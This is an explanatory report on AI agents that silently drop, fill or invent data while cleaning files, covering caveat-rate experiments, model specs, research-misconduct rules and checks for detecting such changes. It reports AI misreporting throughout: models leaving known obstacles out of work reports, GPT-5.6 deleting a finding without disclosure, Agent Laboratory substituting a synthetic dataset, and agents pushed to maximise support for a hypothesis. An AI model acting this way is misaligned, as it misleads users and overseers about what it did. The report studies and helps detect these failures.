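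Five groups of tasks were also tested using the generic request without hints, the closest of these tests to what many users type. Sonnet passed one of the five and Haiku passed two. On the climate data, both models' results with this request were classed as fabricated rows or silent errors, but both models passed when the prompt described the task. With specific prompts, each model passed only two of the five overall. Each combination was run only once, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

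The two Claude models also flagged some hazards far more reliably than others. Sonnet flagged a unit-conversion hazard in all 19 runs and Haiku in 18 of 19. Sonnet flagged a mismatch between a file and its documentation in only one of 19 runs, and Haiku in none of 18. This comparison rests on very little variety in the data, because unit conversion is a listed hazard only in the climate data and the mismatch only in the river data. Many runs also lacked the separate documentation folder, so the agents may have had nothing to compare the file with.

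### What happened when the agent planned first

Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether Haiku would flag more hazards if its instructions made it plan before working. In this set-up, the model first reads the task and writes a short plan covering the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should address. It then does the work as before, and a second stage checks the answer and its format. If the check fails, the model tries again with corrections or passes the task to a human. Nothing in the set-up is tailored to a particular dataset.

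The comparison covers 39 combinations of task and prompt, with three runs of each.

| | Haiku alone | Haiku with planning and checks | Sonnet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat rate | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average task score | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Share of runs passed | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The rate rose from 0.57 to 0.74 for hazards that the prompt did not name, and from 0.76 to 0.93 for hazards that a task required the agent to report, most of which the prompt had pointed to. The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

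If a file has three hazards and the agent flags each independently with probability 0.74, it flags all three 41% of the time (0.74³). At 0.90, it does so 73% of the time, which still leaves more than a quarter of replies incomplete. Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since the models flagged one hazard almost always and another almost never. A user whose file has only unit problems could get complete warnings every time, while a user whose file has a format mismatch might get none.

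Part of the improvement came from a formatting fix rather than from planning. In 22 of 147 runs (15%), Haiku alone wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the scoring program rejected it. The new set-up accepts such answers. Chen and Arifuzzaman estimate that this fix accounts for 14% to 71% of the gain in task score. The range is wide because they no longer had most of the rejected answers and could not rescore them.

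They could not calculate a corrected caveat rate for the same reason. If the program treated every rejected answer as having no caveats, Haiku's rate in the other 85% of runs was about 0.74 / 0.85 = 0.87. Most of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 would then have come from accepting badly formatted answers rather than from new warnings. This assumption is the least favourable to planning, and the true effect of planning is probably between 3 and 16 percentage points.

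Searching for key phrases also introduces errors. An agent may give a clear warning in words the program doesn't search for, or use the right words without acting on them. On the food inspections, GPT-4o-mini's explanation repeated terms from the documentation, but its code didn't follow the documented policy. The planning prompts also shared some vocabulary with a few tasks, although the caveat rate still rose by at least 12 points when Chen and Arifuzzaman excluded those tasks.

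The main result covers one model. When Chen and Arifuzzaman tried the same set-up on GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite, neither improved. GPT-4o-mini ran out of room for its accumulated tool output, and Flash-Lite didn't follow the plan. Nobody has published the same test on the strongest current models, which may flag more hazards without help and so benefit less from the set-up.

### Obstacles left out of work reports

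Results from AI companies cover newer models but not data cleaning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this result and is also pessimistic about the similar scores because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

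*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the omissions to two of OpenAI's tests, where an obstacle might be a missing file. For example, an agent might be unable to open one of three monthly sales files and report a quarterly total without mentioning the problem. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A few blank cells are a less obvious obstacle than a missing file, so the rate for data cleaning could be higher or lower.

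Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, in its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The announcement doesn't include the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%, which would mean very different things to a user. The result also may not apply to silent changes to data, because the tests covered flaws in code, and code that fills every missing value with an average can work exactly as intended.

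A more extreme case suggests how much models can differ. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models several scientific findings to report, one of which could be dangerous, and told them that the reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 deleted the dangerous finding without disclosing the deletion in 57% of episodes. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted it, and always disclosed the deletion when they did. Unlike a shop's order file, the scenario gave the models a reason to conceal something, but it shows that a model can leave out a result that is in its prompt.

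### How often people report their own changes

Human analysts are the natural comparison, but the available figures cover only those who disclosed that they filled in missing values. Sterne and colleagues reviewed medical articles that used multiple imputation and found that only 37% gave the number of filled datasets. That percentage excludes articles that filled gaps or dropped rows without mentioning it.

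The 37% figure is about a technical detail in a published article, while Haiku's 74% caveat rate is about whether a warning appeared at all, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is more open than medical researchers. A fair comparison would give people and AI agents the same messy files and the same request, then check both sets of replies against the changes made.

Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, made a small comparison of how well people and models notice faults. They planted errors in three public datasets and asked four models to repair them. The aim was to improve the predictions of a separate program trained on the repaired data. Two data scientists tried the same task, with an hour for each dataset. On the hardest one, 100,000 rows of hotel bookings, the data scientists achieved no improvement and every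 model achieved less than 1%. It would not have been surprising if both had left these errors unreported.

### Problems the model does not notice

A user hears about a problem only if the agent both notices it and mentions it:

share mentioned = share noticed × share of noticed problems that it mentions.

An agent that notices 90% of problems and mentions 80% of those tells the user about 72% of all problems, as does an agent that notices 80% and mentions 90% of those. The caveat rate alone can't distinguish the two agents, although the first needs to write fuller reports and the second needs to check the data more thoroughly.

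The best-tested explanation is that agents don't notice errors in the data. In the hotel data, Bendinelli and colleagues had added ten days to the time between booking and arrival for every booking in 2016. None of the models found this. They usually began by printing the first few rows, some summary statistics and a count of blanks, but each altered value looked normal on its own. Finding the change required comparing 2016 with other years. The models were much better at spotting a single impossible value or a contradiction within one row.

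The models generally made better repairs when told where the errors were, which supports the same explanation. However, a vague hint sometimes led a model to make a bad repair to a column it would otherwise have left alone.

Chen and Arifuzzaman found that documentation sometimes improved Sonnet's results and sometimes worsened them. On one task that combined several sources, Sonnet passed without the documentation, but when given it, ran out of permitted steps before producing a valid answer.

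### Problems it notices but does not mention

Some of the agents' code shows that they had detected a problem. In the hotel data, o3-mini wrote a comment about fixing negative room rates above a line that replaced them with the median of the other rates. It therefore had the information to report the change, but Bendinelli and colleagues didn't measure what the models told users, so the example doesn't show whether it did.

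OpenAI's tests provide stronger evidence, because the obstacles left out of the reports were known. The effect of the Codex instructions also suggests that an agent may omit something simply because it wasn't told to report it. Ordinary work reports leave out most of what an agent did, as in the programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Without a rule about data changes, the agent has to decide whether a reader would want to know about 40 dropped rows.

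Chen and Arifuzzaman draw a similar conclusion from the planning experiment, arguing that silence depends largely on what the agent is instructed to do and not only on what the model can do. The experiment supports a weaker version of this claim. A model that flags a hazard after planning was capable of flagging it, but it may not have noticed the hazard on the earlier attempt. Planning could have led it to look for problems it had missed, or to report problems it had noticed but left out. The published rates combine these effects.

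Spreafico and colleagues found something similar with duplicate rows. When asked for "data cleaning" in general, the models mostly standardised formats, sometimes filled gaps and hardly dealt with duplicates, but the same models reliably found exact copies when asked to remove duplicates. Whether they used this ability depended on the wording of the request. The experiment tested cleaning rather than disclosure, but models could easily leave out reporting in the same way when a request doesn't mention it.

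Haiku alone flagged only 76% of the hazards its tasks required it to report, even though most prompts had pointed to them. Some of those omissions were probably the rejected answers described above. The rest suggest that a model may leave a problem out of its final answer even when the prompt hints at it.

### Code that drops and fills by default

A third explanation is that dropping rows and filling in missing values are so common in data-analysis code that an agent does both without treating them as decisions. Many tutorials include a line that removes incomplete rows, usually without explaining whose records are lost.

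Bendinelli and colleagues blanked 70% of the Portugal entries for 2016 and 2017 in the country column of the hotel data. Portugal was the most common country in the undamaged 2015 bookings, which was a strong clue to what the missing entries were. But in every run except one by GPT-4o, the models filled the blanks with a new category, "Other". To an analyst using that file, Portuguese bookings would appear to collapse after 2015, and a large group of guests would have "Other" as their country.

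Models also improvised repairs when they had no standard routine to use, so a preference for familiar code can't fully explain their changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified implausibly high fish consumption in some landlocked countries, then multiplied the figures by 0.3, a number that nothing in the data justified.

Gu and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They separated tasks where the right repair was to drop rows from tasks where the model had to work out the correct value from other cells, and compared each model with and without the ability to run code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

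| Model | Dropping rows: without code | Dropping rows: with code | Working out values: without code | Working out values: with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49 | 68 | 48 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 | 67 | 23 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 62 | 51 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 26 | 37 | 31 | 36 |

Code helped all four models more on tasks that required dropping rows than on other tasks. It raised o4-mini's score by 19 points on the row-dropping tasks and lowered it by 3 points on the others. This is consistent with the models deleting rows too readily, but a simpler possible explanation is that deletion is easier to get right. Once a model has found the fault, it can remove a row with one command, while recovering a value requires it to work out how several columns relate.

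The second half of the explanation, that agents don't report these steps because they are routine, is a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing how often agents disclose common and unusual repairs that affect the same number of cells, which none of these studies did.

### Training that rewards finished work

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks score well. If those scores depend on a complete table or a correct number, a model earns no extra reward for reporting that 12% of the values are guesses, and it might score lower if the caveat makes the work look unfinished. Jamie Twiss gave a similar explanation for the made-up column in the IEEE Spectrum test.

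The published benchmarks have this gap. The RADAR benchmark gives marks only for the exact answer, and *DSAEval* gives 40% of its marks for results and 30% each for reasoning and code. In Bendinelli and colleagues' experiment, the agents were scored only on the quality of the resulting predictions. They often submitted one altered dataset after another with little analysis in between, and about 85% of o3-mini's code calls made a new submission. However, this behavior was a response to a score within a task, so it isn't evidence of what training does to a model.

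Users' preferences are less clear than this explanation implies. Spreafico and colleagues surveyed 61 people, 41 of whom worked with data, about answers from language models. Respondents liked ready-to-use results best and tended to prefer one definite approach to several options. But their main complaint about code was that it came without an explanation. Training on ratings from people like these could therefore reward both finished work and disclosure.

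No experiment described here trains the same model with and without a reward for disclosure, so the effect of training on silent changes is still conjecture. Opus 4.8 was better than its predecessor at pointing out flaws in its own code, and the GPT-6.2 models were worse than their predecessors at mentioning obstacles, but neither company has shown which part of its training caused the change.

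## Who decides how data are cleaned when the user says only "clean this"?

A user who types "clean this" asks for a better file without saying which faults matter, how to repair them or what the cleaned data are for. If the assistant doesn't ask, it decides these things itself.

### A survey with 15% of incomes blank

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 people, half in a city and half in the countryside around it. Monthly income is blank for 120 people in the city and 30 in the countryside. Reported incomes average 3,000 in the city and 2,000 in the countryside. The user plans to send the overall average to a government that gives extra funding to regions below 2,200, but hasn't told the assistant this.

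| Treatment of the 150 blanks | Average income | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2,447 | People who didn't answer earn about as much as those who did |
| Fill in the average for the person's area | 2,500 | People who didn't answer earn about as much as others in their area |
| Enter zero | 2,080 | Interviewers left the cell blank for people with no income |

An analyst could defend leaving the blanks out, filling them by area or entering zero. The first two give averages only 2% apart, so an assistant that picked the wrong one of them would do little harm here. Entering zero gives a much lower average, which would get the region its funding.

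An assistant should check the file before asking the user, because other columns may hold part of the answer. If the work column lists most of the 150 people as employed full-time, zero is almost certainly wrong, but if it lists them all as out of work, zero is plausible, though some may have pensions. Only the user can find out what the interviewers' instructions said about people with no income.

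The right way to handle blanks also depends on how the data will be used. An analyst studying how income varies with age can often safely leave the blanks out, under the conditions described earlier. But if the government will use the file to decide which households get a payment, filling blanks by area would give 120 city residents the same invented income, and some could lose money as a result.

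The economics module *Data Exploration & Cleaning* has a similar example, a trial of a savings programme in rural Bangladesh in which 340 of 2,400 household incomes are missing. It suggests checking whether the gaps cluster in one survey round, and says AI can raise this question but not answer it. That is only partly right, because an assistant can count the gaps in each round in seconds, but it can't learn from the file that, say, a flood cut the 2020 interviews short.

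### Delegation and consent

One view is that "clean this" delegates the routine choices to the assistant. People ask for help with a file because they don't want to work through it themselves. If a file has 30 columns and each raises three small questions, an assistant that asked them all would give the user 90 decisions to make, and by the end the user would probably be approving them without reading them.

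This argument is persuasive for stray spaces and exact duplicates, where nearly every user would give the same answer. It is much weaker for the blank incomes, because the assistant needs a fact about the interviews, which it can't get from a user's permission to use its own judgement. Even when the user delegates the choice, the assistant still needs to report it.

The opposite view is that any change that could affect the result needs the user's consent. *Data Exploration & Cleaning* comes close to this. It treats how to handle outliers, missing values and recoding as research decisions and advises against delegating them to AI. It does allow AI to write code for well-defined mechanical tasks if a person checks every line.

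Under this rule, the assistant would rightly ask about the incomes in the survey, but it would also ask about nearly everything else. Removing one duplicate changes a total, and merging two spellings of a town changes a count. The assistant doesn't know which result the user cares about, so it can't tell which changes could affect that result.

Consent also protects people less than it seems to. Few survey managers could say whether they prefer regression prediction or predictive mean matching, and a "yes" from someone who doesn't understand the question adds little. Consent doesn't catch mistakes in carrying out a change either. In another example from the module, a user asks for a column showing who completed secondary school. The data have six education levels, where level 4 is incomplete secondary and level 5 is complete. The user consented to a column counting people from level 5 up,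 but the AI's code also counts those at level 4.

### When a note can replace a question

A middle view is that the assistant should go ahead with steps the user can reverse, disclose them, and ask about the rest. A rough calculation shows where this works. Let c be the cost of asking, p the chance that the assistant would choose wrongly and L the cost of a wrong choice. Asking is worthwhile when

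p × L > c.

Suppose a question takes the user one minute, and there is a 10% chance that the assistant mishandles the incomes. If the assistant neither asks nor discloses its choice, the user finds the mistake only after writing the report, and fixing it takes three hours. The expected time lost is 0.1 × 180 = 18 minutes, so asking is far better. If the assistant discloses the choice and the user reads the note, reversing it takes five minutes. The expected time lost falls to half a minute, which is less than the question would take.

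That result depends heavily on the user reading the note. If only half of users do, the expected time lost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 18 = 9.25 minutes. With these numbers, a note loses less time than a question only if at least 97% of users read it. For stray spaces, where the chance of a wrong choice might be one in a thousand, the expected loss is 0.18 minutes even if the note goes unread, so a question would waste the user's time.

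So the middle view seems right for most cleaning, but reversibility is too weak a test for the incomes. Even if a user later restores the blanks in the file, a government may have already used an average calculated from the filled values. The assistant should leave the 150 cells blank, do the rest of the cleaning, and ask the user one plain question: does a blank mean that the person had no income, or that they didn't give one?

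Sometimes the user won't know what the blanks mean either, since the interviewers may have left years ago. Asking won't help then, and the honest way to report the average is as a range, from 2,080 if the blanks mean zero to about 2,450 to 2,500 if they mean no answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an early version, the default closest to this problem was to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this default as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which context alone can override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions "as appropriate". That test is useful for the survey because entering zeros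 depends on such an assumption and trimming spaces hardly does.

According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects its agents to fill in details on their own when instructions are incomplete, while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. The company published the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it asks for good judgement in situations that the instructions don't address, within the limits of what the person intends.

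*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and reports that a model facing an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. For the survey, that would mean reporting the average both ways. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. An assistant that enters 150 zeros without telling the user does this on a small scale.

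It is less clear how firmly these rules require disclosure. One principle is to control and communicate side effects, but OpenAI now lets users explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Filling a cell may not count as a side effect anyway, because the user asked for cells to be changed. The value of honesty fits better. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But an assistant can say nothing false and still not mention the zeros it filled in, so this value helps the user only if it includes volunteering that information.

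Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. Its standards for a good professional include honesty about what one did and didn't do.

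Both companies therefore come close to the middle view, and Anthropic states it almost outright. Neither position settles the survey case by itself, because somebody still has to judge whether a blank income is "genuinely ambiguous" or a detail to fill in. These documents also describe intended behavior. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The omission of obstacles from GPT-6.2's work reports is consistent with that statement.

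### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

If different reasonable choices usually led to the same conclusion, it would matter little who made them. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this by having AI agents analyse the same data again and again. There were three questions:

- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
- Does AI assistance make programmers slower?
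- Do people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely?

For each question, every agent got the same dataset, the same hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate. The agents decided for themselves how to clean the data, handle missing values, choose variables and build the statistical model. Bertran and colleagues completed 4,946 runs using four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five versions of the instructions. Another AI then reviewed the full record of each run and rejected those with serious flaws, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs (67%).

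Even the runs that passed disagreed on the television question, with some finding a positive effect and others a negative one. Human analysts show similar disagreement. In a study published in 2018, 29 teams analysed the same red-card data, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not.

The instructions also affected the conclusions.

| What the agent was told | Runs the reviewer rejected |
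|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Nothing about the hypothesis | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the support, by any means | 57% |

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The reviewer reduced the difference but didn't remove it. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Users are therefore unlikely to change the answer much by mentioning what they expect to find, but they can change it a great deal if they keep pressing for support.

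These figures don't measure the effect of cleaning alone, because the agents also differed in which variables they adjusted for, which regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and whether they pooled survey years. Isolating that effect would require fixing all of those and varying only how the raw data were treated. The clearest link to cleaning is in the instructions to search for support, which show how an ordinary cleaning step can be used to get a preferred answer. Bertran and colleagues told the agents given those instructions to present data processing as standard quality control, and suggested trimming implausible values and filling gaps as routine steps that could strengthen the result.

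The agents also had to document every methodological choice, including exclusions and missing data, but this alone didn't make their conclusions agree. A reader who sees an accurate and complete note that an average uses 850 reported incomes still doesn't learn that another defensible treatment gives 2,080.

More detailed instructions may narrow the spread of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. This was one method on one dataset, and agreement with the team's result doesn't make that result correct. But the clustering suggests that much of the disagreement comes from choices that a person could have made in advance.

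### Choices that a fixed checklist misses

One remedy is a standard list of questions about blanks, duplicates, outliers and so on, which the assistant must either ask the user or answer in its report. However, it is hard for whoever writes the list to anticipate the choices that matter.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) re-examined 204 of the red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with scripts from 19 of the human teams. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions using a codebook fixed in advance, and a third of the 1,120 decisions they extracted didn't fit it. ForkSCOPE instead uses language models to extract every decision from each script and its written report, without a preset codebook, and to group those that are different answers to the same question. People then review the doubtful groupings.

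This produced 317 questions with 777 different answers. The questions included nearly all of the codebook's eleven decision points, but 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the codebook, including several that more than half of the analyses had reached. One of the choices found was to switch off all of the software's warnings. Few people would think to put that on a checklist, even though those warnings are often the only sign that a conversion has failed.

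The total of 317 is approximate. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping step on identical input, they got between 281 and 317 questions. The common questions were much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses reached in one complete run of the system appeared again in another. The evidence comes from a single dataset and research question.

They also looked for decisions that appeared in the code but not in the written report, which is close to this report's definition of a silent change. These made up 7% to 9% of all decisions. Each script contained about 18 decisions, so a typical analysis left one or two unmentioned, even though the agents were told to document everything. The rate is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. It also covers every kind of analytic decision, not just changes to data. Human teams weren't clearly better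 at reporting their decisions. From the written reports alone, the system could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams', though this is a weak comparison because there were only 19 human teams.

Some of the choices were linked to the verdict on referee bias. A statistical model using 36 of the questions explained 49% of the variation in the agents' verdicts, or 29% when tested on analyses that weren't used to fit it. The method for calculating standard errors contributed 11 of the 49 percentage points. The handling of players with no skin-tone rating, a cleaning decision much like how to treat blank incomes, contributed 4. The handling of missing values in the other variables had no clear link with the verdict.

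Cleaning therefore seems to have mattered here, but less than the choice of statistics. Even the link with missing skin-tone ratings could be a coincidence. Its p-value was 0.037, and testing 36 questions with no real effect would produce about two p-values below 0.05 by chance. The agents also chose their own combinations of methods, so an apparent effect of one choice may be due to another that was often made with it.

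### When the user is a researcher

An undisclosed change to research data can raise the question of misconduct. The US regulation 42 CFR Part 93 governs research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. It defines falsification to include "changing or omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented" in the research record. Making up data and reporting them is fabrication, a separate form of misconduct.

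Silent changes can fit these descriptions. A dropped row is omitted data, and 150 zeros entered for people who refused to answer are changed data at best. Imputation isn't falsification in itself, because a paper that reports which incomes are estimates and how the researcher made them represents the research accurately.

But a finding of misconduct requires more than an inaccurate record. The evidence must show that the researcher probably departed significantly from accepted practice in their field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is not misconduct. The revised regulation, which institutions have had to follow since January 2026, defines "knowingly" as acting with awareness of the act, and "recklessly" as acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

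If a researcher publishes the average of 2,080 without realising that the assistant entered the zeros, they neither intended the change nor knew of it, so the case depends on whether they were reckless. A researcher who had no reason to expect invented values, and who read the assistant's summary, has a good claim to honest error. The claim is weaker if they knew that assistants sometimes fill gaps without saying so and published without comparing the two files. Each public warning makes it harder to argue that the risk was unknown, and OpenAI already tells users on its help page to review the code and assumptions before relying on a result.

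A researcher who asks an assistant to distort results can still be held responsible for the distortion. In their most insistent instructions, Bertran and colleagues told the agent to maximise support for the hypothesis and not to mention this in its report. If a researcher gave those instructions in a real study, the saved conversation would be strong evidence of intent.

The requirement of a significant departure from accepted practice may protect more people than it should. If papers in a field rarely describe their data cleaning, as Van den Broeck and colleagues observed of medicine in 2005, a researcher who leaves it out has arguably followed accepted practice. The published average is still wrong, and the journal needs to correct it whether or not anyone committed misconduct. A researcher who learns about the zeros and then uses the same average in a new paper or grant application does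 so knowingly and can no longer claim ignorance as a defence.

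## Why are these changes harder to spot than an invented dataset?

A user who gets a cleaned file back will probably glance at it before relying on it. They might read the column names, check that the row count and averages seem reasonable, and look for a customer they know. Looking for that customer would expose an invented dataset, because the record would be missing or wrong. But if the assistant altered 2% of the rows, the customer's record is probably fine, and so is almost everything else the user looks at.

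### Seven quick checks

The table shows whether each check would expose each kind of change.

| Check | Filled cells | Dropped rows | Converted types | Invented labels | Wholly invented dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | No | No | No | No | No |
| Column names | No | No | No | Only if they are in a new column | Only if the assistant guessed the names |
| Row count | No | Yes, if the user knows the old count | No | No | Probably, if the user knows the old count |
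| A few familiar records | Only if one had a gap | Only if one is gone | Only if one was affected | Only if one has a new label | Almost always |
| Column averages | No for average fills, yes for many zeros | Only if unusual rows went | Only if unusual values went | Text has no average | Only if the user knows the real ones |
| Plausible ranges | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Only with a list of valid labels | Rarely |
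| The code runs | No | No | No | No | No |

The file name doesn't help in any of these cases, because software can save any data under any name. An assistant that made up data after the real file failed to load might guess the wrong column names, but ordinary cleaning keeps the real ones. A row count reveals dropped rows only if the user knows the exact original number, since someone who remembers "about a thousand customers" won't notice that 980 remain.

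Filling missing values with a column's average leaves that average unchanged, as the earlier derivation showed, so a careful user who compares the average before and after will see no difference. In the file of ten orders, the check fails because pandas had loaded the column as text, so the user had no original average to compare with the wrong one.

Range checks have a similar weakness. An average lies between the smallest and largest values, so a cell filled with it will pass if the real values do. A date with its day and month swapped is still in the right year. A range check would catch an order of 1.2 in a shop where nothing costs less than 100, but it wouldn't catch most made-up data, since a language model can easily generate believable values.

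Code that runs without errors is also weak evidence that its output is correct. Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write database queries for 100 questions, using three prompts. The queries ran 82% to 84% of the time but gave the right answer only 20% to 24% of the time. About half of the right answers came from queries with a fault in their steps. This can happen when, for example, a query leaves out a filter that would not have changed that result.

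The clearest difference is therefore in familiar records. Looking up one known customer will usually expose a wholly invented file, but it can miss changes made elsewhere in a real one. Large partial changes are still easy to notice. Few users would overlook the loss of half their rows, and filling 30% of incomes with zero lowers the average by 30%.

### A column with no gaps

A blank cell shows that a value is missing. A user who asks for a clean file probably sees blanks as the problem, so a column without any looks finished. It looks the same whether the assistant recovered the real values, guessed them or deleted the incomplete rows.

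An economics study whose data gaps were filled by hand in Excel shows how well a complete column can hide guesses. The study, by Almas Heshmati and Mike Tsionas, appeared in the Journal of Cleaner Production in 2023 and covered green innovation in 27 countries from 1990 to 2018. They described their data as a balanced panel, which means that every country has a value for every year, and listed 783 observations for each variable, exactly 27 countries times 29 years.

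According to Retraction Watch's *No data?* (2024), the problem came to light when a PhD student working with the same data, who knew it had large gaps, asked Heshmati how he had dealt with them. Heshmati had used Excel's autofill function, which extends a trend from neighbouring cells. Where a country had no values at all, he had copied another country's. He told Retraction Watch that he had unintentionally left the explanation out of the paper.

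Smith (2024), in *How (not) to deal with missing data*, counted nearly 2,000 missing observations, or 13% of the dataset. Autofill had produced negative investment figures for seven years of South Korea's data. Because negative values were impossible, the economists replaced them with the positive figure for the following year, which removed the one fault a range check would have caught. The journal retracted the paper about three months after the first news report, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls paper by economist who failed to disclose data tinkering* (2024).

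The student was suspicious because the data looked too complete. Someone who didn't know the sources would have had no reason to doubt the 783 observations.

### What spot checks can find

A spot check means picking rows at random from the cleaned file and looking each one up in the source. If a share a of the rows is altered, the chance that n lookups find at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Share of rows altered | Chance that 20 lookups find one | Lookups needed for a 95% chance |
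|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 598 |

These figures assume that the user compares whole rows. If the assistant altered one cell in 2% of the rows and the file has ten columns, a user who checks single cells at random will find a change once in 500 checks on average. Twenty checks give a 4% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500. Comparing whole rows also matters for an invented dataset, because a made-up "yes" will match the real answer about half the time.

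A small spot check can also miss these changes. If 14% of the rows were altered, checking 20 rows would still turn up none of them about 5% of the time. A user who checks only the five customers they know well has about a 10% chance of finding a problem that affects 2% of rows, and perhaps less, because well-known customers tend to have complete records.

Checking rows of the cleaned file against the source can't reveal dropped rows, because every row that remains may match perfectly. To find a missing row by lookup, the user has to pick rows from the original and look for them in the cleaned file. If 2% are gone, it again takes 149 lookups to have a 95% chance of finding one, whereas comparing the two row counts takes seconds.

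A 2% change to the data can matter a great deal. If a script drops the largest 2% of orders, and their average value is ten times that of the rest, the average order value will be 15% too low.

Random lookups are inefficient when a user has the original file and suspects a particular change. Looking up one cell that was blank in the original shows whether the assistant filled it. In the order file, looking for the two largest orders would reveal the loss on the first try.

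### Traces in the numbers

Some changes leave statistical traces that a user can look for without the original file. But all of them also have innocent explanations, and some altered files show no such traces.

If a script fills 20 of 1,000 incomes with the average, 2,487.31, that odd number would appear near the top of a list of the most frequent incomes. A spike at 2,500 would be much weaker evidence of filling, because people often round their incomes and a minimum wage puts many workers on the same pay. If the script predicts a separate value for each person, there may be no spike.

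Low variation is an unreliable sign that values were filled in. Filling 30% of a column with its average lowers the standard deviation by 16%, which someone with last year's survey might notice. Filling 2% lowers it by only 1%. In a sample of 1,000 people with roughly bell-shaped incomes, the standard deviation varies by about 2% through chance alone, so nobody could detect the smaller change from the standard deviation. Low variation can also be real, for example if all the respondents work for one employer, and filling gaps with zero usually increases variation.

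Nobody visits a clinic 2.4 times, so a 2.4 in a column of visit counts is probably an average or a prediction. Published averages can be checked in the same way. If a report gives an average of 2.37 visits for 20 people, the total would be 47.4 visits, which is impossible. A total of 45 visits among 19 people does give 2.37, so one of the 20 answers is probably missing or filled in.

This test on averages fails for groups of 100 or more, because any average with two decimals can then come from some whole-number total. Decimals in a column of counts can also be harmless, because pandas normally turns whole numbers into decimals when a column has gaps, so a 4 can become 4.0 without changing its value. Filling gaps with the most frequent count adds no fractional values to find.

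Group sizes that don't add up can be a sign of dropped rows. If a report describes 850 patients, of whom 412 are men and 431 are women, seven are unaccounted for. A script may have dropped them between one calculation and the next, or they may have given another answer for sex, or none. If a script drops rows before it calculates anything, the group sizes will still add up to the reported total.

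In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In some tests, they secretly reversed 30% of the labels in the data, so even a perfect method should have scored only about 70%. In one run, a system called Agent Laboratory reported 71%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another, it created its own synthetic dataset and reported a believable 66%. Neither paper disclosed the change. Even the 71% was only a faint clue that something was wrong, because a small sample can exceed the expected ceiling by chance.

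### How people check AI-written analyses

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. One method was to compare the output with other sources online. This works for a historical date but not for a shop's order file, which has no counterpart online.

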